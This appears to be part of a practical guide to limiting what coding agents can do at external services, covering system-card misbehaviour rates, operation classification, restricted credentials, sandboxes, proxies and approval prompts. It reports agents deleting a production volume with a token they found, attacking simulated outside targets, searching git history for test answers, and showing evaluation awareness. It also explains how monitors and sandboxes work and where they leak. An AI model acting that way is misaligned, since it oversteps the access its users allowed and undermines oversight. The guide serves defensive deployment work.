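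The comparison warrants some caution for two reasons. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness might explain its better behavior. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. Second, Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, which could make its misbehavior harder to detect. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be detectable without the reasoning, so this problem probably matters more for subtle failures.

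The UK AI Security Institute found worse behavior in an outside test, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These results strongly support writing down which systems an agent may access, although cybersecurity challenges are very different from work on billing software.

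### What a low rate means over many tasks

Suppose a model does something its user would strongly object to in 0.1% of tasks, about midway between the simulated rates for Astra and Sol. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of such actions is 10. If the tasks are independent, the chance of no such actions is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

A company with 200 developers who each give an agent ten tasks a week reaches 10,000 tasks in five weeks. The coffee shop's owner, at ten tasks a week, would need almost twenty years. But the owner has roughly a 39% chance of at least one such action in the first 500 tasks, about a year's work. In practice, incidents may cluster. If every project folder at the company holds the same production token, for instance, the average could still be ten per 10,000 tasks while most of the damage happens in one week.

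OpenAI's rates come from its own projects and count only the last turn of each session, though a real session may have many, so they are not forecasts for other companies. The monitor can also miss misbehavior. When OpenAI tested an earlier version on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severity 3, it caught 97.6% over repeated runs. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant kind of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity-3 cases at that level. It could therefore undercount a new kind of failure.

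A model with no failures in 500 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would mean about 60 failures in 10,000 tasks.

The tests also measure different damage from the kind agents can cause through external services. The destructive-actions evaluation measures whether a user's edits survive. Developers can often restore a lost edit from git or a backup, but they cannot take back an email sent to 4,000 subscribers. The evaluation also does not measure duplicate effects, so a model could get a perfect score and still charge a customer twice by retrying a payment after the service's reply was lost.

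### Choosing a model

Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single card. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions in one card and 0.88 in the next, and OpenAI warns that such values can shift because it retests older models from recent versions. Severity rates are even harder to compare across cards. Between April and September, OpenAI revised its severity levels and expanded the categories of misbehavior it tracks from 6 to 11, so the rise from 0.01% for GPT-5.5 in April to 0.135% for Sol in September may not reflect a thirteenfold increase in severity-3 misbehavior. OpenAI's percentages are even less comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies run different tests.

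A cheaper model may be less careful, but price is an imperfect guide. Luna had the lowest avoidance score of the GPT-5.6 family, and Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 falls short of its more capable recent models on alignment. However, in OpenAI's workplace tests without the confirmation policy, the mid-priced Terra had an unwanted outcome 13.5% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the more expensive Sol.

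Some safeguards in product announcements are meant to prevent misuse and have little to do with accidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards against cybersecurity and biology misuse. Those safeguards are a reason to release Fable to everyone, but they give the coffee shop's owner no particular reason to expect it to pick the right database.

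The evidence on a model can also change after its release. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September, once to stress that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. It has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, so anyone deploying GPT-6.2 should use that card instead of Astra's. OpenAI lists new cards and addenda on its *Deployment safety* page. It也 published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the preceding six months. Such behavior can also change a developer's risk estimate. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

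## Classifying each operation before the agent may call it

Even the best-scoring models sometimes overstep, so a deployer should decide in advance what an agent may do at each external service. The deployer first lists every operation the agent or its code could reach, then uses the facts about each one to decide whether the agent may call it freely, only with an idempotency key, only with approval, or not at all. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a write so that the service performs the write at most once, even if it receives several requests with the same key.

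### Listing the operations

To start the list of operations, the deployer should use each service's API documentation to record everything permitted by each credential the agent can read. An agent with a terminal can use a credential for anything it permits without a dedicated tool, as the agent at PocketOS did. The deployer should then add the operations that the integration code will call, since that code may later run with a more powerful key.

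According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an MCP server returns a list of its currently available tools in response to a `tools/list` request. The list may span several pages and may depend on the credential, so the deployer should fetch every page using the credential the agent will have.

The list can also change. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server the user has approved can often gain new capabilities without further approval. A deployer can save the list, periodically compare it with a fresh copy, and classify any new or altered tool before the agent uses it.

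### What to record

For each operation, the deployer should answer seven questions:

1. Does it read or write?
2. Is repeating it harmless?
3. Does it accept an idempotency key?
4. Can a later query show whether it took effect, and after what delay?
5. Can someone undo it?
6. How many records can one call touch?
7. Who outside the organization would notice?

The service's documentation should answer most of these questions. Where it doesn't, the deployer can send the same write twice in a sandbox and count the effects, or assume the operation belongs in the riskiest class.

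The delay in question 4 is easy to overlook. In the simulated mail service that Li built, a search of sent mail lags by 120 seconds. An agent that searches after 30 seconds finds nothing and may send the email again. Li's ticket service has a search with the same lag but also an up-to-date list of recent tickets, so the record should name which one to query. One of the simulated social networks has no way to list posts, so an agent can never check whether a post went through.

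### Six operations from the coffee shop

The tables below classify six operations the coffee shop's agent might call. The payment entries mostly follow Stripe's documentation, and the deletion entries follow the PocketOS case. The mail and ticket entries follow Li's simulated services, as does the speed of payment read-back. Real products vary, so a deployer should check the entries against the service in use.

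| Operation | Type | Is a repeat harmless? | Takes a key? | How to check the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List customers | Read | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Create a charge | Write | No, it charges again | Yes | List charges, at once |
| Refund a charge | Write | Only for a full refund | Yes | Look up the refund, though the bank may still reject it |
| Send an email | Write | No, it sends again | No | Search sent mail after 120 seconds |
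| Update a ticket's status | Write | Usually | No | List recent tickets, at once |
| Delete a storage volume | Write | Yes, the volume is already gone | Not needed | List volumes |

| Operation | Can someone undo it? | Reach of one call | Who outside would notice? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List customers | Nothing to undo | Many records, read only | Nobody | Allow |
| Create a charge | By refund, minus fees | One customer | The customer | Allow with a key |
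| Refund a charge | Rarely | One charge | The customer | Require approval |
| Send an email | No | Every recipient | Every recipient | Require approval |
| Update a ticket's status | Yes | One ticket | The customer, if the system sends notices | Allow if it sends none |
| Delete a storage volume | Only from a separate backup or within a grace period | Everything on the volume | Possibly every customer | Withhold |

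**Charges.** According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, every POST request accepts an idempotency key, and Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different parameters. Keys may expire after 24 hours, and Stripe treats a request with an expired key as new. A key therefore prevents a duplicate charge if the agent retries the same evening, but may not if the agent reruns a billing job the following week.

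A key also doesn't prevent a charge that nobody wanted. "Allow with a key" suits sandbox charges and a billing job whose amounts the owner has approved. An agent charging a live card during its session should need approval as well as a key. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* similarly has users approve sensitive money movements.

Li's simulated refund is harmless to repeat, but it would be wrong to classify some Stripe refunds that way. Stripe's *Create a refund* explains that a second full refund produces an error, while partial refunds can continue until the whole charge has been refunded. If an agent refunds $5 of a $20 order, doesn't receive the reply and tries again without an idempotency key, the customer gets $10 instead of $5.

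Refunds are also hard to reverse. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, Stripe lets a business cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through its dashboard, so an agent using the API can't do it. If the refund can't be canceled, *Canceling a refund* tells the business to charge the customer again. With bank debits, the customer may also dispute the payment and get the money back a second time from their bank. An idempotency key can't prevent this, because the second credit doesn't come from the business.

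When emails have no idempotency key and can't be recalled, someone should approve the text, the recipients and the number of messages before the agent sends them. For the monthly job's receipts, the owner has to approve the code and the template before the job goes live.

**Ticket updates.** Marking a ticket "resolved" twice leaves it resolved, but a late retry could overwrite a change a colleague made in the meantime. A conditional update avoids this because the service applies it only if the ticket still has the status specified in the request.

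Deleting a volume is the most dangerous operation in the table, even though repeating it does no further harm. Adding monthly billing never requires deleting a volume, so the owner loses nothing by withholding that operation from the agent. Listing customers is the least dangerous operation, but it puts personal data into the agent's prompt, so the owner may prefer a tool that returns fewer fields.

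### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

An MCP server can answer some of the seven questions itself through tool annotations, which are optional labels describing how a tool behaves. The protocol introduced them in March 2025. Four of them are true-or-false hints, which the Model Context Protocol schema defines as follows:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
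| `destructiveHint` | The tool may do more than add things | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. By default, a client (the part of the harness that connects to MCP servers) should assume that a tool without annotations makes changes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, according to a March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026). At that time, no MCP client showed the hints in its approval prompts.

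The hints also leave out much of what a deployer needs, including keys, the delay before an effect becomes visible, and the number of records a call can touch. Li gave each simulated tool a fuller contract, which adds the query for checking a write, the delay before the write becomes visible, and a compensating action (one that offsets the effect, such as a refund).

Even accurate hints can give the wrong impression. A server can truthfully mark a tool that charges a card as non-destructive, because the tool only adds a charge. An example in the documentation of Nuxt, a web framework, marks a tool that deletes a user's account as both destructive and idempotent. Both labels are correct, but a client that treated idempotent tools as safe would delete accounts without asking. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, marks every tool as open-world because all of them contact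 Outreach's own systems, so the hint can't help a client tell those tools apart.

### Hints from an untrusted server

The server's author writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against what the tool does. A malicious author can label a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files, and an honest one can mislabel a tool by forgetting that a lookup also changes something.

The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Under the schema, clients should also never base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked during the design how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore such flags entirely. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint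 and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

Hints are mostly dangerous when they remove a check. If a client skips approval because of a false read-only label, the user has no chance to refuse the call, whereas a false "destructive" label only causes an unnecessary prompt. A client can reasonably skip approval based on a read-only hint if the deployer's own organization wrote or reviewed the server. For other servers, the client should follow the deployer's own table. Most clients don't make this distinction and trust any installed server.

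### Whether the protocol now has keys or status queries

The protocol still has no standard idempotency key. The changelog for the July 28, 2026 revision doesn't list one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In March, a developer proposed a key for the protocol's Python toolkit in *support tool retry on timeout via idempotencyKey param in CallToolRequestParams* (MarlzRana, 2026), but the proposal is closed. A server's author can still accept a key as an ordinary argument, so each tool's list of inputs is worth checking.

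Every call carries a request ID, but this can't serve as a key because if the connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again with a new ID, and the server has no standard way to recognize the repeat. The break also counts as a cancellation, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says only that the server "should" stop work, so the original charge may still go through.

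An optional extension called Tasks provides limited support for status queries. It lets a server answer a tool call with a task ID, which the client can use to check progress through `tasks/get`. This helps with long jobs, because the client can save the ID and resume checking after a crash. But the server decides whether to create a task. It also generates the ID, so if the reply containing it gets lost, the client has no ID to use with `tasks/get`.

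An earlier version of the Model Context Protocol let clients list their tasks. The proposal for the tasks extension removed that method because many servers can't reliably match tasks to callers. An agent that loses the reply to a charge request therefore still depends on the payment service's own features, such as idempotency keys or a list of charges.

### Where the classification misleads

By convention, GET requests only read data, but some services break this convention. Suppose the coffee shop's receipts contain a link that cancels a subscription with one click. An agent that opens the link to test it sends a GET request and cancels a customer's subscription. Other services use POST for everything, including reads. The deployer therefore has to check what each operation does as well as its method.

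An operation can also reach further than its name suggests. At PocketOS, deleting one volume also made its backups unavailable to the customer. Before recording a deletion's reach, the deployer should find out what else the service removes with the object and where it keeps the backups.

An update that looks internal may send email. For example, Stripe emails a customer about a refund if the shop has turned on that setting and Stripe has the customer's email address. Ticket systems can have similar settings, and an administrator may turn one on months after someone classified the operation as sending no email. The classification table therefore needs another check when the account's settings change.

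A single parameter can also change an operation's effect. Stripe's refund request accepts a reason, and choosing "fraudulent" adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists. If the agent picks that reason for an accidental double charge, it could block the customer's next payment. The rule for refunds should specify which reasons the agent may use.

General tools don't fit in a single row. The MCP specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a database query as text and runs it. It can count the shop's subscribers or delete them all, and one fixed set of hints has to cover both. A shell is even broader, since it can send any request to any service it can reach.

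A deployer should classify a general tool by the most damaging operation that its credentials permit. For the coffee shop, `execute_sql` with full database access belongs in the same class as deleting a volume. The owner could replace it with a tool that only looks up one customer's payment status, and the agent could use that tool freely. But withholding a deletion tool does little to prevent deletions if the agent has a shell and can read a token that permits them.

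## Limiting credentials, network access and environments

Classifying an operation only records a decision about it, so to rule the operation out, a deployer has to remove the agent's credential, its network connection or both. Limits on accounts and credentials come first because the service enforces them regardless of what happens on the agent's machine.

### Separating test from production

The agent should work in accounts that hold no real data or money. For payments, it should use a sandbox and a key that works only there. Stripe recommends creating a separate sandbox for a new integration instead of using the "test mode" sandbox that comes with every account. Test mode shares some settings with live mode, so changing a setting there might also affect real payments, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*.

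The agent can start without the owner's account. Stripe's *Sandboxes* describes a command, `stripe sandbox create`, that sets up an anonymous sandbox with working keys and requires no registration. But connecting a plugin or MCP server can still give the agent access to the owner's live account. Stripe offers a plugin that gives agents "live account data", so the owner should check which account a plugin or MCP server signs in to.

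The coffee shop's database and mail service need separate test accounts too. Railway lets customers limit a token to one project, so if the shop keeps staging and production in different projects, a staging token can't delete a production volume. Even from a test account, a trial run can send 4,000 real emails if the owner fills the test database with real customers' addresses.

### Narrowing each credential

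The billing job will eventually need a live key, and that key should permit as little as possible. With a restricted key, the owner chooses None, Read or Write for each kind of object in Stripe, and the default is None. Stripe recommends a separate restricted key for each service. A reasonable starting point for the monthly billing job would be:

| Resource | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PaymentIntents (Stripe's record of a payment) | Write | The job creates one for each subscriber |
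| Customers | Read | The job looks up whom to charge |
| Payment methods | Read | The job finds the saved card |
| Refunds | None | The owner issues refunds by hand |
| Payouts | None | The job never sends money to a bank account |
| Everything else | None | The job doesn't use it |

The owner can test these permissions by running the whole job in a sandbox with a matching test key. If a permission is missing, Stripe rejects the request with an error message that includes the permission's name. The key's request log also shows which permissions the job never used. Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the permission each request needs.

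Commercial billing software may need much broader access. Lago, which makes such software, asks for a restricted Stripe key with access to seven resources, six of them with Write permission, including refunds. It warns that a key with fewer permissions will "silently break" payment collection or the notifications Stripe sends to Lago. Because a key that is too narrow can cause failures without visible errors, the sandbox run should also check that payments arrive.

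Even the narrow key in the table permits serious mistakes. Stripe's three settings apply to a whole kind of object, so a key that can charge one customer $20 can charge any customer any amount. Databases allow finer control. The owner can create a login that can add rows to the payments table and read the customers table but cannot drop either table.

A credential should also stop working when the task it was issued for ends, so that a copy left in a forgotten file can't be used. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, gets a new token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Stripe lets a key's owner expire it manually or schedule its replacement. The old key can keep working for up to seven days after it is replaced, unless the owner chooses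 to expire it immediately.

Finally, the owner can limit where a key works. Stripe lets customers attach an access policy to a live key so that it works only from certain IP addresses. If the agent finds the live key on the owner's laptop and tries it there, Stripe blocks the request and notifies the owner. The policy doesn't help if the agent can log in to the shop's server and send the request from there.

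### Searching for credentials the agent could find

PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to the task, so the owner should search more than the current project. Stripe's prefixes make its live keys easy to find. The first command below lists files in the home folder that contain one, and the second lists past changes to the project that added or removed one:

```
grep -rlE "(sk|rk)_live_|sk_org_" ~
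git log --all --oneline -G "(sk|rk)_live_|sk_org_"
```

Neither command prints the key, so an agent can run both without copying a secret into its prompt. Running them through the agent shows what it can read. The second command matters because a key deleted from a file remains in the project's history, and Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The owner should revoke any key found in the history.

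Many services issue tokens with no recognizable prefix, so finding them means looking through environment variables, `.env` files and the places where command-line tools store logins, such as `~/.aws/credentials`. If the owner has logged in to a cloud host's command-line tool, the agent can run that tool without reading the token, so the cleanup includes logging out.

Both Codex and Claude Code can block reading of files that must stay. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to deny commands access to every `.env` file in a project. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so it blocks only what the user lists. Its `denyRead` setting stops shell commands from reading a file, but not Claude's own file-reading tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also applies its permission rules against reading to shell commands, so such a rule blocks both.

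### How Codex's sandbox enforces its limits

An execution sandbox restricts what a running program can reach, unlike a Stripe sandbox, which is a test environment. The operating system applies the restrictions to the program and everything it starts, so a script gets no more access than the command that launched it.

On a developer's own machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and lets them change files only in the workspace (the project folder and temporary folders). Some folders inside the project are read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history. Codex asks for approval before a command goes beyond these limits, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the default mode, commands can still read files almost anywhere on the machine, so the search for credentials has to come first.

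On macOS, Codex enforces its sandbox with Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp. Windows had nothing suitable, so OpenAI built its own sandbox, which Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

Wiesen's first version tried to block network access by changing the environment variables that tell programs where to send their traffic, so that they pointed to a dead address. This stopped many common tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and replaced it. In the current version, Codex runs offline commands under a separate Windows user account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account, even if a program ignores the variables.

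In Codex's cloud version, a setup script first installs packages, with full internet access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. Users originally couldn't give the agent internet access. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, they asked for this option because, for example, an agent may need a package they forgot to install during setup.

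Users can now allow particular domains and restrict requests to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. By convention these methods only read data, so the method restriction suits an agent that needs documentation or packages. It would block the coffee shop's agent from making a trial charge, which takes a POST request, but it wouldn't stop the agent from opening a GET link that cancels a subscription.

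The local version has domain rules too, but they are easy to misconfigure. One setting turns on network access and another enforces the rules, so a user who changes only the first gives commands unrestricted internet access.

### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

Claude Code's sandbox uses the same tools on macOS and Linux, but Anthropic documents several different defaults:

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Claude Code |
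|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No |
| Where can commands write? | Workspace and temporary folders | Working folder and a temporary folder |
| What can commands read? | Almost everything | Almost everything |
| Can commands reach the network? | Not until the user turns it on | Through a proxy, with a decision on each new domain |
| On Windows | Has its own sandbox | Works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment |
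| If the sandbox can't work | Refuses to run the command | Runs the command without it |
| Not covered | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools | Local MCP servers, file and web tools |

The user can set `failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't start, which it doesn't do by default.

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after asking the user. But if the user has already allowed all commands that start with `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, that permission also covers the retry, so no prompt appears. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents all retries outside the sandbox.

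Neither sandbox covers everything the agent can do. An agent with no network access in its shell can still issue a refund through an MCP server that runs elsewhere and holds a payment key. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put its file tools and local MCP servers behind the same boundary.

### Letting integration tests reach a service

Cutting off the network works well for editing code, but an agent writing billing software has to test its requests to the payment company. Simulated services can answer some of those requests, but the final tests have to run in the payment company's own sandbox.

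A connection can fail even when it is permitted. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, a developer's tests couldn't reach an outside API from Codex, and another user suggested that the tests were ignoring the proxy settings. Claude Code has the same problem with most database drivers, which open their own connections and so can't reach even an allowed host from inside the sandbox.

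Anthropic's workaround is to run the affected script outside the sandbox, with approval for each run. The script then has the user's full access, and Claude may be able to edit it between runs. On Linux, the coffee shop can more safely run its database tests inside the sandbox, because a sandboxed command can connect to a server that it started itself. One script can start an empty database, run the tests and shut the database down.

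After an incident with its own products, Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is best treated as granting access to every function available there. Stripe receives test and live requests at the same address, so a rule that allows trial charges also allows real ones if the agent finds a live key. The payment company Polar gives its sandbox a separate address, `sandbox-api.polar.sh`, so a domain list can allow tests and block real payments.

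### A proxy that holds the key

For a service like Stripe, the deployer can put a proxy between the agent and the network. A proxy is a program that receives each request, decides whether to pass it on, and can change it first. For the coffee shop, it would work as follows:

1. The sandbox blocks every route to the network except the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox where the agent can't edit it.
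2. The agent's code uses a placeholder instead of a payment key.
3. The proxy checks the address, the method and the operation against a short list, such as creating a customer or a PaymentIntent.
4. It removes whatever key the request contains and attaches the restricted test key.
5. It counts the request, and refuses it if the session has reached its limit.
6. It forwards the request to Stripe and records the result.

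The fourth step prevents a live key from working even if the agent finds one. The proxy replaces the key, so the charge takes place in the sandbox. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to replace the key, so the agent's tools must trust the proxy's certificate.

Some products already include parts of this design. In Claude Code, a user can "mask" a credential so that commands receive a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. This requires an experimental setting for decrypting traffic. The proxy replaces only the placeholder, so a live key from another file would still go through unchanged. Cowork's proxy, by contrast, rejects any request to Anthropic's own API that doesn't contain the token issued for that session.

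Cloudflare lets customers write a short function for each host, which runs outside the agent's sandbox and adds the credential to requests. A proxy can also inspect what a request would do. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy in Claude Code's web version checks that the agent is pushing code only to the branch the user chose before it attaches the real GitHub token.

Hiding the key prevents the agent from copying it or using it elsewhere, but the agent can still make any request on the list. If the list includes changing customer records, the agent can change the wrong customer's record.

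### Capping requests and spending

A cap on requests limits the damage a mistake can do. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks requests by hostname, so a deployer who wants to count them has to supply a custom proxy. Claude Code's domain lists don't apply to traffic sent through the custom proxy, so that proxy has to enforce them too.

Suppose the proxy allows 100 writes per session across all three of the coffee shop's services. The first month's billing script, which makes three writes per subscriber, would stop after 33 subscribers instead of 4,000. A limit on speed would give the owner time to stop a faulty run, since billing everyone at 30 charges a minute would take more than two hours.

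The live billing job needs different caps that limit money as well as requests. Stripe takes amounts in cents, so a program that converts dollars to cents twice would charge $2,000 for a $20 subscription. A limit of $25 per charge would block the first such request. If the whole job ran twice by accident, a monthly limit of $84,000, 5% above the expected $80,000, would reduce the number of customers charged twice from 4,000 to about 200.

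These caps don't prevent the first wrong charge, and a $20 charge to someone who canceled last week is within every limit. They can also interrupt correct work, because retries count as requests. A limit of exactly 4,000 could leave some subscribers unbilled after a few dropped connections. When a cap stops a job, the owner needs a record of which requests went through before running the job again.

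### What sandboxing costs and saves

Developers have mostly measured how much sandboxes reduce interruptions. In Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly, and neither measures how much damage the sandbox prevented.

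Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Letting routine commands run in a sandbox without approval can therefore improve safety, because users see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

Agents also need help working within limits. Betts and colleagues found that Cursor's agent kept repeating a blocked command without asking for the permission it needed. After they changed the error output to state which restriction had caused the failure, agents recovered much better. A deployer who builds a proxy should make it state which restriction blocked a request, because an unexplained refusal looks like a network fault and leads to retries.

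Stronger isolation can reduce performance and reliability. Cursor rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Anthropic used one for Cowork, but at first any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside.

### When users switch the limits off

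The main practical objection to sandboxes is that people disable them when they obstruct work. Wiesen writes that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. The users whose files GPT-5.6 deleted in July 2026 had turned on full access. Betts and colleagues report that only a third of Cursor requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox at the time of writing, although a gradual rollout may explain some of the rest.

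Companies can prevent users from turning off an agent's restrictions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules for the company's own staff that prohibit full-access mode and that users can't override. The network policy allows requests to expected domains and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also logs how often the network sandbox blocks a request or prompts for approval, and uses the results to find settings that need adjusting. Claude Code similarly lets administrators require its sandbox.

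A strict rule works only if ordinary tasks still succeed. If the coffee shop's agent needs the payment sandbox every day, the owner should allow it through the proxy in advance, so that nobody gets frustrated and turns off the agent's sandbox entirely. Someone who insists on giving the agent full access can do so inside a container that holds only test keys and has its own firewall. The agent can damage anything in the container, but it has no credential for the live shop.

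## Checking actions and scripts before they run

Even with tight access limits, an agent using the coffee shop's billing key can still charge the wrong customer. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. A check just before an action runs can stop this. The check can be a person's approval, a fixed rule, or a second model's judgment.

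### What people catch

To get human approval, the harness shows the proposed action and waits for a person to respond. That person may know something from outside the session, such as that a customer canceled by phone, but the prompt often gives them little information about the action. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

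Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of the prompt matters. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about actions an agent had proposed. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had stated. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
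|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Only 20 people used each prompt, and the final gain, from rearranging the facts, could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people let through about a quarter of the unsafe actions. At 33 seconds per decision, 100 decisions would take 55 minutes.

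### Why frequent prompts stop being read

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

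The testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so people protecting their own database might refuse more often. But the decline suggests that people pay less attention as they see more prompts.

Users who read every approval prompt will rarely find an action worth refusing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted the user for approval, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused 7 of those. A user who read every request would have read about 100 for each one the reviewer refused.

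Many prompts also name a script without showing what it does, as with the billing script described earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

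Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved over that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

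People seem to pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users who rejected a plan probably just wanted a different approach, but they had at least read it.

### Rules that run before each action

A fixed rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the condition it tests) and an enforcement (the response). In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, and a rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a family member.

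The coffee shop's owner decided earlier that the agent may update tickets freely unless the update sends the customer an email. In AgentSpec's language, that rule could read:

```
rule @inspect_ticket_update
trigger
    UpdateTicket
check
    customer_gets_email
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent updates a ticket, AgentSpec runs `customer_gets_email`, a short function the owner must supply to check whether the update will email the customer. If it returns true, AgentSpec asks the owner for approval; otherwise the update goes ahead. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider. Checking a rule's condition took about 3 milliseconds on average in the paper's coding experiments.

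Wang and colleagues report that their rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions on a benchmark of risky Python programs. The rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless and let those run. The researchers had written the rules for the benchmark's 25 categories of risk, so a deployer who can't list every risk in advance will probably catch a smaller share of unsafe executions.

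A model can also write the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases it had not seen. However, some rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule meant to protect critical configuration files recognized only the files named in its examples. When asked to prevent a household robot from pouring liquids dangerously, o1 banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. A person should therefore try such rules on ordinary tasks before relying on them.

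When a rule leaves the decision to the user, its protection depends on the user's judgment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

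Another group of users first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the actions outside the task that the assistant asked about. "Never" is the safer rule for an operation the task doesn't need.

### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

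A second model can assess actions that no rule covers. In Claude Code's auto mode, such a model replaces most approval prompts. Interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users therefore see the shell command prompts described earlier mainly if they choose manual mode.

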